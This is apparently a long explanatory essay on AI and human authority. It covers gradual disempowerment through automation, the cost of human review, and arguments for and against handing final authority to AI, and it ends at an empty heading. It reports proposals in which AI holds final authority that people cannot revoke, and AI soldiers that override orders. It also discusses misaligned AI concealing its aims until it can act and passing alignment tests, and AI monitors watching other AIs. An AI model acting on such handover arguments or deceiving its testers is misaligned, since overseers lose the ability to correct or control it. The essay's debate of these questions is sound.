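AI may also be better than people at pursuing whatever an institution rewards, including things that harm people. Recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive, and more capable systems could find and exploit psychological weaknesses much faster. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. An ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could keep spreading even if it ruined people.

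Trouble in one institution then spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and win rules that let them replace more. A remedy in one institution can also cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, it makes up for the lost wages, but people then depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

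The final step is disempowerment. In the milder version, people grow richer but direct an ever smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to Indigenous cultures in North America, which can now produce more elaborate art but have little influence over the states around them. In the extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities. Either outcome could happen without any AI plotting against people, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

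The process could start while most people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values long before full automation.

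### What governments have needed from people

How worrying this is depends on how much of people's political power comes from being needed. Dean Ball, in the essay that launched his team's blog at OpenAI, argues that power has rested on labour throughout history. A ruler needs soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and taxpayers to fund the government, and enough of these people must be willing to cooperate. Ball quotes David Hume's remark that political leaders have nothing but opinion to support them. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, data centres could supply the revenue that now comes from people's work, and AI could run much of the bureaucracy. The government would then have little reason to bargain with the public.

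A written constitution might not help. Ball borrows the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who doubted that they alone could restrain people in power. Ball thinks people can be on their way to disempowerment even while they still vote for their representatives. By contrast, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They may well keep those rights, but a right is only useful if somebody can make the government respect it, and until now a government that ignored its citizens risked strikes, tax revolts and mutinies.

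Like Madison, Ball would set one power against another so that no small group can dominate the rest. But he does not want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be badly balanced.

The closest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or other natural resources and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that citizens of these states tend to take less part in politics, while the government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, and it is certainly not true of Qatar, the rentier state that Mechanize admires. A government funded by oil can be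 generous, but its citizens have no way to insist on it, and Qataris have little say in who governs them. Drago argues that when oil money has reached ordinary people, it has usually been because they posed a credible threat to the state, and that automated policing could remove that threat.

Norway is a more encouraging case. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Consistent with this history, *Position* concludes that governments should legislate to tax AI now, while they still need their citizens. But neither Norway nor Qatar shows what happens when a country no longer needs people to do the work, because both still do, even if most of Qatar's workers are foreigners. Mechanize's evidence about welfare spending has the same limitation. Governments expanded pensions when they depended on workers, who voted and expected to grow old.

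### Whether a firm keeps its human reviewer

The competitive pressure that both sides describe consists of many small decisions by firms. Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle claims and has people review each one, at a cost of $40 a claim. The reviewers find an error in 2 per cent of claims, and each error would have cost the insurer $500, so review saves an average of $10 a claim. Because review costs more than it saves, the insurer drops it, whatever it thinks of the AI or its staff. A rival that keeps its reviewers will have to charge $30 more per claim or accept lower profits.

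Human review becomes worthwhile if each error costs the insurer more than $2,000, which is $40 divided by 2 per cent. If the insurer's errors seriously harm customers and a new law makes it pay $2,500 for each one, review saves $50 a claim, more than the $40 it costs. An insurer that has dismissed its reviewers is then at a disadvantage, so competition keeps people in the process instead of pushing them out. Other changes can reverse the decision again, as the table shows.

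| Situation | Cost of review per claim | Claims with an error | Cost of each error | Saving from review per claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40 | 2% | $500 | $10 | Drop |
| Law raises liability | $40 | 2% | $2,500 | $50 | Keep |
| Higher liability, but AI makes half as many errors | $40 | 1% | $2,500 | $25 | Drop |
| Higher liability, but reviewers miss half the errors | $40 | 2% | $2,500 | $25 | Drop |
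| Original liability, but software makes review cheaper | $8 | 2% | $500 | $10 | Keep |

Whether people stay therefore depends on the law as well as on what AI can do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which each firm chooses how many AI agents to run and how much to spend on checking them. Firms spend more on checks when they face greater liability and less when the agents behave better. If nobody has to pay for failures, firms spend as little on checks as is feasible.

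Small changes in cost could have large effects. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked figures in company briefs drafted by another AI. The reviewer almost always looked up everything or nothing, switching near the point where the checks began to cost more than they saved. The experiment tested only one AI model as the reviewer, so it isn't direct evidence about people. But a firm that follows the arithmetic above would behave the same way, so a modest change in liability could lead it to keep or eliminate a whole department.

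If the law requires a review, the firm must decide whether AI is still worth using. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, the cost of checking may limit the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Using AI to copy figures from documents is worthwhile even if a person checks every one, because checking is much quicker than copying. In work that is mostly judgement, checking an answer can take nearly as long as reaching it, so the firm gains little from the AI. The cost of review, which led the insurer to remove people, would then lead the firm not to use AI.

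Catalini and colleagues nevertheless consider human review unstable. Firms that automate junior work no longer train the people who would have become senior reviewers, so expertise becomes scarcer and more expensive. Each time the remaining reviewers correct the AI, they also produce data for training their replacements. A firm might try to save money by having one AI check another, but similar models tend to miss the same errors. The cheaper review might therefore catch much less, which would undermine the last row of the table.

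Liability also doesn't address Kulveit's main concern, because it rewards the insurer for preventing errors, not for employing people who have wages to spend and can go on strike. If the AI becomes good enough, human review will cost more than it saves at any plausible level of liability, and the insurer will dismiss its reviewers even though the law is working as intended. Legislators could require human review anyway, and Kulveit and colleagues include such rules among their possible remedies. But they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule gives up, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may grow faster than those with it.

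### Whether societies can choose the direction of technology

The main reply to both forecasts is that people choose what kind of technology to build. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine an airline that wants cheaper and more reliable aircraft maintenance. It could buy a tool that tells an untrained worker which screw to turn, made by a developer that hopes eventually to replace the worker with a robot. Or it could buy one that helps a trained mechanic interpret diagnostic data, decide which tests to run and practise on unusual faults. Both tools use AI for the same purpose, but the first makes the mechanic's expertise worthless while the second makes it more valuable.

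Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies favour tools that automate work even when the alternative would be more productive. Skilled workers who are hard to replace can demand high pay, so managers may automate their jobs to keep more of the money for shareholders, even if the firm produces less. AI developers have built their businesses around selling automation, and many of them also regard machines that exceed all human abilities as the field's highest goal. Acemoglu and Johnson trace how that vision came to dominate AI research in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. Acemoglu again called for a change of direction in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026).

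If they are right, Mechanize cannot infer that full automation is more productive from the fact that firms adopt it. But this should do little to reassure people who fear gradual disempowerment, because it means firms may remove people who are still worth employing.

Choosing a direction also requires knowing where a technology leads, and the economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubts that anyone does. One example from Acemoglu and colleagues is a tool that helps teachers tailor lessons to each pupil. Gans argues that it might make teachers more effective, but it might also allow many more people to teach, which would help pupils but lower teachers' pay. Mass literacy also lowered the pay of the few who could already read and write, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. Gans would rather look for costs that the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. The insurer's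 liability does this by making the insurer pay for the harm it causes, so no official has to predict which kinds of AI will be good for workers.

Others object to the assumption that society will not intervene. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and society can only adapt to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this view even in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, where every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody seriously resists. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The criticism is a little unfair, since *Gradual Disempowerment* does explain why opposition might fail and proposes ways to strengthen people's influence. Still, it describes the pressures on people in much more detail than how people might resist them.

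Jedlička adds that people respond to forecasts before the predicted events happen. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A forecast of mass unemployment might provoke strikes and bans that prevent it, or it might convince engineers that resistance is pointless. Drago accuses Mechanize of encouraging the second reaction, and argues that a company that really believed its goal was inevitable would not need to work for it. That does not follow, because the founders want to hasten full automation even though they believe it will come whatever they do. One of their reasons is that it could bring medical cures for people alive today, but they are still responsible for the effects of hastening it.

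Mechanize's founders argue that bans fail when a technology brings large and rapid gains that nothing else can provide. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, and in the 1990s the US government abandoned its attempt to restrict strong encryption within five years, as the software spread over the internet. The founders also discuss two technologies that people have held back from. The United States came close to giving up nuclear power, which they say was easy because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same job at a similar cost. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation, but nobody has developed it. They accept that cloning is a counterexample, but say that a cloned child would take decades to give any country an advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence.

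Nuclear weapons are more ambiguous evidence than the founders suggest. Only nine countries have them, although many more could build them, so treaties, alliances and threats have kept most governments from acquiring a weapon of enormous military value. But no treaty has led the great powers to give theirs up, and those are the countries that lead in AI.

Drago complains that Mechanize's rule is unfalsifiable, because the founders can always decide afterwards that a technology people refused was not important enough. But the rule can be applied in advance, and it predicts fairly clearly that no great power will give up AI altogether. Its prediction about full automation is less clear. If AI that assists people worked nearly as well as AI that replaces them, a country could refuse full automation with little loss, much as the United States turned away from nuclear power.

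Drago thinks investment could make AI that assists people competitive. Governments subsidised renewable energy when it was far more expensive than fossil fuels, and costs fell as production grew, until it could compete without help. He would like similar investment in personal AI systems that work only for their user, and in specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He warns that the opportunity may not last, because people who have lost their incomes to automation cannot buy tools to help them compete with it.

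Mechanize answers with the example of a robot cleaner, since even the best vacuum cleaner needs somebody to push it. This is a strong point about cleaning, where a person's time limits how much work gets done. In the insurer's case, keeping a person involved at first cost $30 a claim, but after a change in the law it saved $10 a claim.

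## The case for handing final authority to AI

People could lose final authority through competition without anyone deciding they should, but some writers think people should give it up deliberately once they have an AI that deserves it. The best known is Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who defended the idea in *Against Against Handover*, published on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. He complains that critics conflate two views. Successionists believe that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if it kills people or violates their interests. Handoverists believe that people should put human interests first, and that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals and values people want it to have. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and considers successionism very bad.

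He starts from a liberal view of government, in which the state exists to help individuals achieve their own goals by providing services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collect rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities will eventually use them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. But a city can dismiss rubbish collectors it dislikes, while whether people could dismiss a ruling AI depends on the kind of handover they choose.

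### Alexander's five versions

Alexander describes five versions, from weakest to strongest. In the weakest, "Kemalist AI", politicians still govern, but the army consists of AIs that are loyal to democracy rather than to any person. Alexander shares Ball's worry that rulers will no longer need the cooperation of workers and soldiers once AI can replace them. Whoever commanded the military AIs could then seize power. If the law required several officials to approve each order, those officials could seize power together. Alexander can imagine requiring 51 per cent of voters to approve every order with private cryptographic keys, but he thinks this unlikely. He would rather have AI soldiers that refuse to join a coup. The name "Kemalist" recalls the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. That army is an awkward precedent because it removed several elected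 governments.

In "President Claude", Alexander imagines that a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. A perfectly aligned future version of Claude, Anthropic's model, runs in 2028 against four human politicians, including JD Vance and Gavin Newsom. It is smarter than they are, cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and has opinions closer to the reader's own. Alexander asks why anyone would reject it just because it is made of silicon.

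In the "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI on her political views, perhaps by writing essays or answering a questionnaire. The AI negotiates with the other citizens' AIs and votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare. Alexander hopes this would avoid both corrupt representatives and the tricks that interest groups play on busy voters in California's ballot measures. The citizen can overrule her AI and vote directly at any time.

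Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the debate, lists the last two versions as "Night Watchman" and "God". Political philosophers use the first term for a state that protects people from violence and otherwise leaves them alone. "God" is the strongest version, and Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, a critical essay about attitudes in San Francisco, takes this to be the one Alexander prefers. In the passage she quotes, he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. He asks why they should not then simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

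This ranking does not match how much final authority people would lose. Voters in the Parliament of Angels can overrule their AIs, so they arguably keep final authority. Under Kemalist AI, supposedly the mildest version, nobody can overrule the AI soldiers, even if they mistake a lawful order for a coup. Alexander accepts that this would already be a handover, and a more final one than today's dependence on human soldiers.

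### How *AI 2040* would transfer authority

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains a detailed plan for reaching something like Kemalist AI. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action and in 2040 under the plan. *AI 2040* has six authors, including Thomas Larsen and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look*.

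In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains the plan's stages. He contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself. The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. In the early 2030s, companies train better models within a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AIs about as capable as the best human experts.

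Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment. Because they may not be trustworthy, they work in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. The hope is that the AIs working on alignment will eventually design a new kind of AI that researchers can prove to be aligned.

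Around 2040, once people are very certain that they have succeeded, governments give AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons. Humans keep the "policy layer", so presidents still make everyday decisions, but the AI refuses if one attempts a coup or tries to launch the missiles for no reason. Superintelligence comes only after this handover. It follows quickly in the scenario, but Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long to make it safe.

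This gives AI less power than the "God" version does, but AI would probably still have final authority. Alexander says the AIs will let humans run policy because the AIs are fully aligned. People would then govern only because the AIs allowed it, and would have no independent way to take the weapons back.

### The argument for a handover

The case rests on four premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced AI would be wiser and more impartial than people, and would therefore make better decisions.
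2. People govern badly, and powerful AI will make tyranny easier.
3. People can verify that an AI is aligned before they give it power.
4. The alternatives are unstable, so people who refuse a good handover will probably get something worse.

The argument for handing final authority to AI depends on both the claim that people govern badly and the claim that someone can verify an AI's alignment. Someone who accepts the first but doubts the second has no reason to hand over power yet.

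*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) defends handing final authority to AI more fully than Alexander does. The pseudonymous blogger, who wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, expects AI to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. The blogger argues that developers can train an AI to be compassionate and scrupulous, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to morality. Letting people veto such an AI's decisions would be like letting a novice overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Limiting the AI to giving advice would not be enough either, because people ignore moral advice they dislike, as many do when they decide that eating meat is wrong but keep eating it.

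The chess comparison is misleading in one respect. Carlsen and the novice both want to win, but people disagree about what a government should aim for. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics. Totalists want the greatest total welfare, even if that means an enormous number of lives barely worth living. Critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if it is good enough, so they might find the totalists' ideal world worse than an empty one. Greater intelligence would help an AI pursue either goal, and choosing the wrong one would be disastrous.

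Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to look for the moral truth and follow it. If there is none, the AI should compromise between the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half would become totalists, 30 per cent would put the interests of people who already exist first, and 20 per cent would accept a critical level, the AI would decide as a parliament with those proportions would. But nobody has done this reflecting, so the AI would have to predict the result, and people would have no election to check its prediction against.

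The case also depends on how bad human rule would be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without moral guidance, the likely result of human rule, would have less than 10 per cent of that. Suppose the best world is worth 100, human rule is worth 1 and a failed handover is worth nothing. A handover is then worth trying if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. If failure is instead worth minus 100, the chance must be above 50.5 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend such a gamble and wants strong evidence of alignment first.

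The premise about tyranny is more persuasive, since Alexander's worry about military AI does not depend on any theory of morality. But somebody still has to train the AI, and a would-be tyrant could choose its values during training instead of seizing power later. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building the AI through an international project, or requiring the leading companies' models to agree on a plan before they get any power. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes, a problem Catalini and colleagues warned about when one AI is used to check another.

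### Whether anyone could verify alignment

Before a handover, Bentham's Bulldog would want good evidence that the AI was not scheming. Evidence of alignment could come from examining its internal workings, or from seeing it behave well even when it had a chance to misbehave. The AI would also need stable preferences, willingness to revise its values, far greater intelligence than people have, and skill in philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge. It would also have to prove itself on less important decisions, such as running a company.

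Good behaviour may be weak evidence that an AI is aligned, however. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo warns of failures that become obvious only when it is too late. A misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide its aims until it no longer needs to. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be aligned or deceptive, and it passes a test that every aligned AI passes. If 90 per cent of deceptive AIs also pass, the chance that it is aligned rises only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If just 5 per cent of them pass, the chance rises to about 95 per cent.

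Nobody knows how often deceptive AIs pass alignment tests, because the most dangerous ones are those nobody has identified. Under *AI 2040*, researchers would deliberately create misaligned AIs and study them in secure conditions. This would help, but an AI made deceptive on purpose may be easier to catch than one that becomes deceptive by accident. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than any test, but it would show only that the AI met a formal definition of alignment, and people could have chosen the wrong definition.

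Bentham's Bulldog replies that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead, partly because a misaligned superintelligence would probably have killed or disempowered them by then. But people need to know before they hand over power, and they would have to build the superintelligence to find out this way. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI is benevolent.

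Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments follow the plan, and he and his colleagues see only a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like the plan will happen. He thinks people could probably solve alignment with enough time, but does not expect them to have that time.

### Whether the alternatives are unstable

Bentham's Bulldog thinks people will probably lose control in the long run whatever they decide. Staying in charge forever would require extraordinary coordination to resist the advantages of letting AI decide. Having AI preserve today's values would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. If people did neither, competition would determine which values survived, and these might be neither good for people nor morally right. The remaining option is to hand control to AIs that reflect carefully on what is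 right.

But competition might continue after such AIs took charge. An AI that spent its resources on moral reflection might lose to one that spent everything on growing. To prevent this, the reflective AIs would need enough power to suppress their rivals. Bentham's Bulldog wants regulators to tightly control who may build AI. But if such controls are feasible, people might also be able to use them to keep AI from becoming capable enough to displace humans.

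The *AI 2040* team have a more immediate worry about instability. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The agreement with China might not last either, and a country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips could develop a dangerous military AI after a little over a decade. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes estimates of about a 50 per cent chance that the deal collapses or seriously degrades before 2040, and about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project reaches top-expert AI undetected by then.

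Kokotajlo's plan would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment, but by his team's own reasoning, a long pause is likely to break down. Governments might then feel pressure to declare an AI safe because they were running out of time. One commenter in the same discussion thinks people would lose control even sooner, because no amount of regulation could contain millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann.

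The premise also takes for granted that somebody will build superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

### Consent, reversal and self-rule

Teslo asks where most people's consent would come in. President Claude offers the clearest answer, since voters would amend the constitution and then elect the AI. If the AI had to run for re-election and leave office if it lost, people would still have final authority. The "God" version has no second election, so one generation would be consenting for all later ones.

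Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could hand authority to AI systems by giving them the vote. If AI systems can have experiences and interests, liberal principles may require governments to give them political rights. As these digital minds multiplied, they would outnumber human voters and come to make nearly all the decisions. But before an election, the owner of a data centre might create a million digital voters who agreed with her.

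Bentham's Bulldog also argues that democracy may be valuable only because of the decisions it produces. Few people think that children should vote, or that voters who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments to develop. On this view, if a handover protected billions of digital minds for every person who lost influence, it would be worth the loss. This argument relies heavily on digital minds being able to suffer, and on AI treating them better than people would.

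The blogger Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handover to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. He answers the objection that people could not take power back by pointing out that humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But people who keep power this year can still hand it over next year, whereas once a far more capable AI controls the weapons, they can recover power only if it lets them. The legal process would therefore work if the AI was aligned but fail if it was misaligned, which is when people would most need it.

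A reader's comment on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that human institutions might continue to exist formally but atrophy. A parliament that had made no serious decision for fifty years might not be able to govern even if the AI stepped aside. *AI 2040* includes a plan for reversal, but it is meant for the collapse of the treaty with China. Either side could then destroy the other's new data centres, so that neither could use the extra computing power to race ahead.

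Even if the AI governed well and never abused its position, Teslo would still object that people had become the comfortable inhabitants of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. Alexander associates such discomfort with a nationalist wish to have one's own group in charge. But the same complaint would apply to a kind and competent human king whom nobody could remove, so it need not be a prejudice against machines. Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* reports that Amodei also compared government by AI to autocracy when he denied wanting it. Whether self-rule matters even when it leads to worse decisions is a philosophical question that evidence about AI's abilities cannot answer.

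### Successionism

Successionists believe that AI does not have to serve people at all. Teslo regards Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man" as the best account of this view. Davis proposes that humanity might fulfil its purpose by creating its successors, and writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". She and Elon Musk both compare humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. Another advocate, Dan Faggella, hopes for a "worthy successor".

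The view that humans are a bootloader for AI has some appeal if what matters is how much intelligence or goodness the universe contains, regardless of which species supplies it. Parents can be glad that their children will outdo them, and people might feel the same about AI. But a bootloader has a purpose only because a programmer gave it one, and evolution had no such plan for humans. The fact that people can build their successors does not mean they should. The successors might also have no experiences, in which case nobody would enjoy what they achieved. Even wonderful lives for them would not justify killing the people already alive. Teslo says there is little she can say to people who welcome extinction.

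The boundary with handoverism is less clear than Alexander suggests. In a footnote, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog prefers Faggella's "worthy successor" to an "eternal hominid kingdom". He would let humans keep the solar system but have AIs use the rest of the universe for whatever is morally best, even if most people disliked the result. This would spare humanity, but it doesn't fit Alexander's definition of handoverism, which requires putting human interests first.

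### Who actually supports a handover

Alexander and Bentham's Bulldog openly defend some form of handover, and the AI Futures Project recommends a plan that leads to one. The evidence about AI companies is weaker. Parekh reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff", but this does not show that he wants one. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes an Axios report about an Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is several years old, and it is unclear whether a god that people keep in a box would have final authority.

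In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The inference from Amodei's writing is doubtful, since *Machines of Loving Grace* seems to leave final authority with people. Williams also says a handover is extremely unpopular with the public.

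According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, with a higher share among core staff inside them. The estimate is her impression from conversations, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing her essay. It may also count people who expect a handover but do not want one. The AI developer she quotes at the start of the essay told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he could not see where else humanity would go after superintelligence, and he was more afraid that everyone would die.

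## The case for keeping people in charge

People who reject a handover have two main answers to the developer who told Teslo he could see no alternative. Some would build very capable AI but reserve final authority for people. Others would not build the most autonomous or most capable systems, at least for now. Both groups talk about "human control", but only the first has to explain how people would govern machines smarter than they are.

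By late 2026 the debate over whether people should stay in charge had spread well beyond the AI industry. In his TIME essay *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Will Marshall (2026) warned that key decisions across global society could soon pass from people to machines. NDTV Profit reports that Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, appealed to the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth. His argument will not persuade people who do not share his faith, but there are secular arguments too.

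### Ball's defence of human primacy

Human primacy is the view that people should keep final authority however capable AI becomes. Dean Ball, who named the "silent consensus", defends it without claiming that people will always be the better thinkers. In Hyperdimensional, he criticises the common argument that AI is a mere tool which recognises patterns but lacks "genuine understanding". He thinks this argument is complacent, and hard to maintain when AI makes progress on problems that people have failed to solve for decades or centuries. If people's authority depended on their being more intelligent than machines, it would end once machines caught up.

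Ball instead bases people's claim to stay in charge on their past. Humans built the first societies, worked out morality and law, and made and recorded history. He regards humans as stewards of this inheritance, and thinks stewardship includes taking part in what the philosopher Michael Oakeshott called "the conversation of mankind". He accepts that machines which have read nearly all of the written record are, in a sense, heirs too. But in his view, as reported in The Harvard Salient, the conversation remains a human one even if AI systems join it.

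The argument that people should stay in charge because their ancestors built civilisation is not very convincing by itself. The descendants of a hospital's founders have no right to choose its surgeons two hundred years later. People have a claim on their civilisation because they have to live in it, whoever built it.

Ball also argues that people's lives can go better or worse and that they bear the consequences of their own mistakes. He says he does not lose his standing as a citizen when his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. Bentham's Bulldog compared a human veto over a wise AI to a novice overruling a chess champion. Ball's argument is a good reply because people don't need expert skill to decide how to spend their own lives.

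Ball's argument supports people keeping their rights, but not people staying in charge. The neighbour with better judgement is also a citizen with a vote. If AI systems turned out to have lives that could go well or badly, the same reasoning would seem to give them a say, and they might soon outnumber people. To conclude that people should stay in charge, Ball must either assume that AI systems have no interests of their own or simply prefer his own species. He is open about this preference and calls himself a human chauvinist.

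Some critics say that people have no control to lose, because nobody steers the world now. Ball agrees that nobody does. The human primacy he has in mind is only that humans collectively have more influence over the Earth than anything else, because no other species seriously competes with them for resources. That is compatible with almost any distribution of power among people, including a very unequal one.

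### Which people would be in charge

Ball's remedies have attracted this complaint. According to The Harvard Salient's hostile review of his lecture, he thinks the main way to preserve human primacy is to stop creating AI that could seriously threaten it. He would restrict the use of data and set clearer limits on the powers of AI systems. He would even give up some classical liberal principles by confining certain information about AI to a trusted few, and might nationalise the industry. He prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation because he fears that bans would drive development underground, as the war on drugs did with narcotics. He also hopes for AI that expands people's own abilities by helping them ask "new and bolder questions".

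The reviewer replies that this would give a monopoly to a handful of companies, presumably including Ball's employer, and that taxpayers would in effect pay them a ransom. If only a trusted few have access to the most powerful systems, only they will ask the bolder questions. The reviewer also doubts that more knowledge would make them care about anyone else's freedom.

Part of this is unfair. An incentive need not be cash, and a dangerous method can be kept secret while the public still benefits from it. Governments hide the design of nuclear warheads, yet anybody can buy electricity from a reactor. But secrecy does make it harder for outsiders to check what the insiders are doing, and there are already few insiders. In November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and people were making the decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that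 without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. At the time, Congress had not required commercial developers to test their systems for safety.

Defenders of human primacy could answer that bad human rulers can at least be removed, since they grow old, quarrel with their allies and depend on people who may refuse to obey. But AI soldiers and officials would weaken that dependence, which is why Alexander wants military AIs that refuse to join a coup. The defenders' answer therefore holds only if power stays divided. Ball argued on OpenAI's blog for setting one power against another, and his trusted few would be less alarming if they included judges, legislators and rival companies with the access and authority to stop one another.

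### Amodei's line between governing and doing tasks

Ball's account of primacy leaves open which kinds of human rule are acceptable. Amodei's statement of 25 November supplies a test. He writes that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. It would also apply to an AI company that seized power, whether it kept that power or gave it to its model. AI could help citizens find common ground and resolve conflicts, but the citizens would still decide.

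The comparison with autocracy is a persuasive argument against an AI that nobody can remove, but less so against Alexander's President Claude, if voters could elect it and later dismiss it.

Amodei considers the automation of particular tasks separately. He thinks it will often save lives, but he would consider slowing or stopping some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. He expects governments, companies and individual consumers each to decide some of these cases, and does not want any single authority to settle them. He also expects that people will often want to "stay in charge" even where AI would decide better, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of an Axios report.

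But governing consists largely of tasks. Suppose a welfare ministry lets one AI system assess claims, another hear appeals and a third draft the rules, which a minister signs. Each step might be sensible, and none alone puts AI in charge of the government. Ball worries that delegations like these could add up until people lose effective authority. Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite point. He calls Axios's description of the view inside Anthropic uncharitable, and says that of course people will hand some decisions to AI, as he does whenever he uses a coding agent.

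The minister has kept her authority if she can still undo the delegation, which means she can repeal the rules and has staff who could administer different ones. If she can only sign documents, she has probably lost it, although the law still describes her as in charge.

The firmest limit in Amodei's statement is on AI that builds AI. Anthropic said in early November 2026 that it did not think Claude could safely build successive frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". This calls for special caution because mistakes could accumulate. If Claude built a successor with a subtle flaw, the successor might pass the flaw on to the next model, and with each generation people would understand less of the process they were supposed to be checking.

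Anthropic's position is a judgement about safety that could change, not a promise. "Meaningful" supervision could describe anything from a team that understands every important design choice to a few managers who read a summary. Under this position, Claude might also do nearly all of the work as long as somebody supervised it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated. Such reports would let outsiders judge whether the supervision was real.

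Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. The complaint seems fair, but by the same reasoning Anthropic's own statements cannot prove much either. His better evidence is that Anthropic refused to let its existing models be used in autonomous weapons, even in the face of legal sanctions. He says no other AI company did the same. But he has also written that such weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy.

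### How people might govern machines cleverer than themselves

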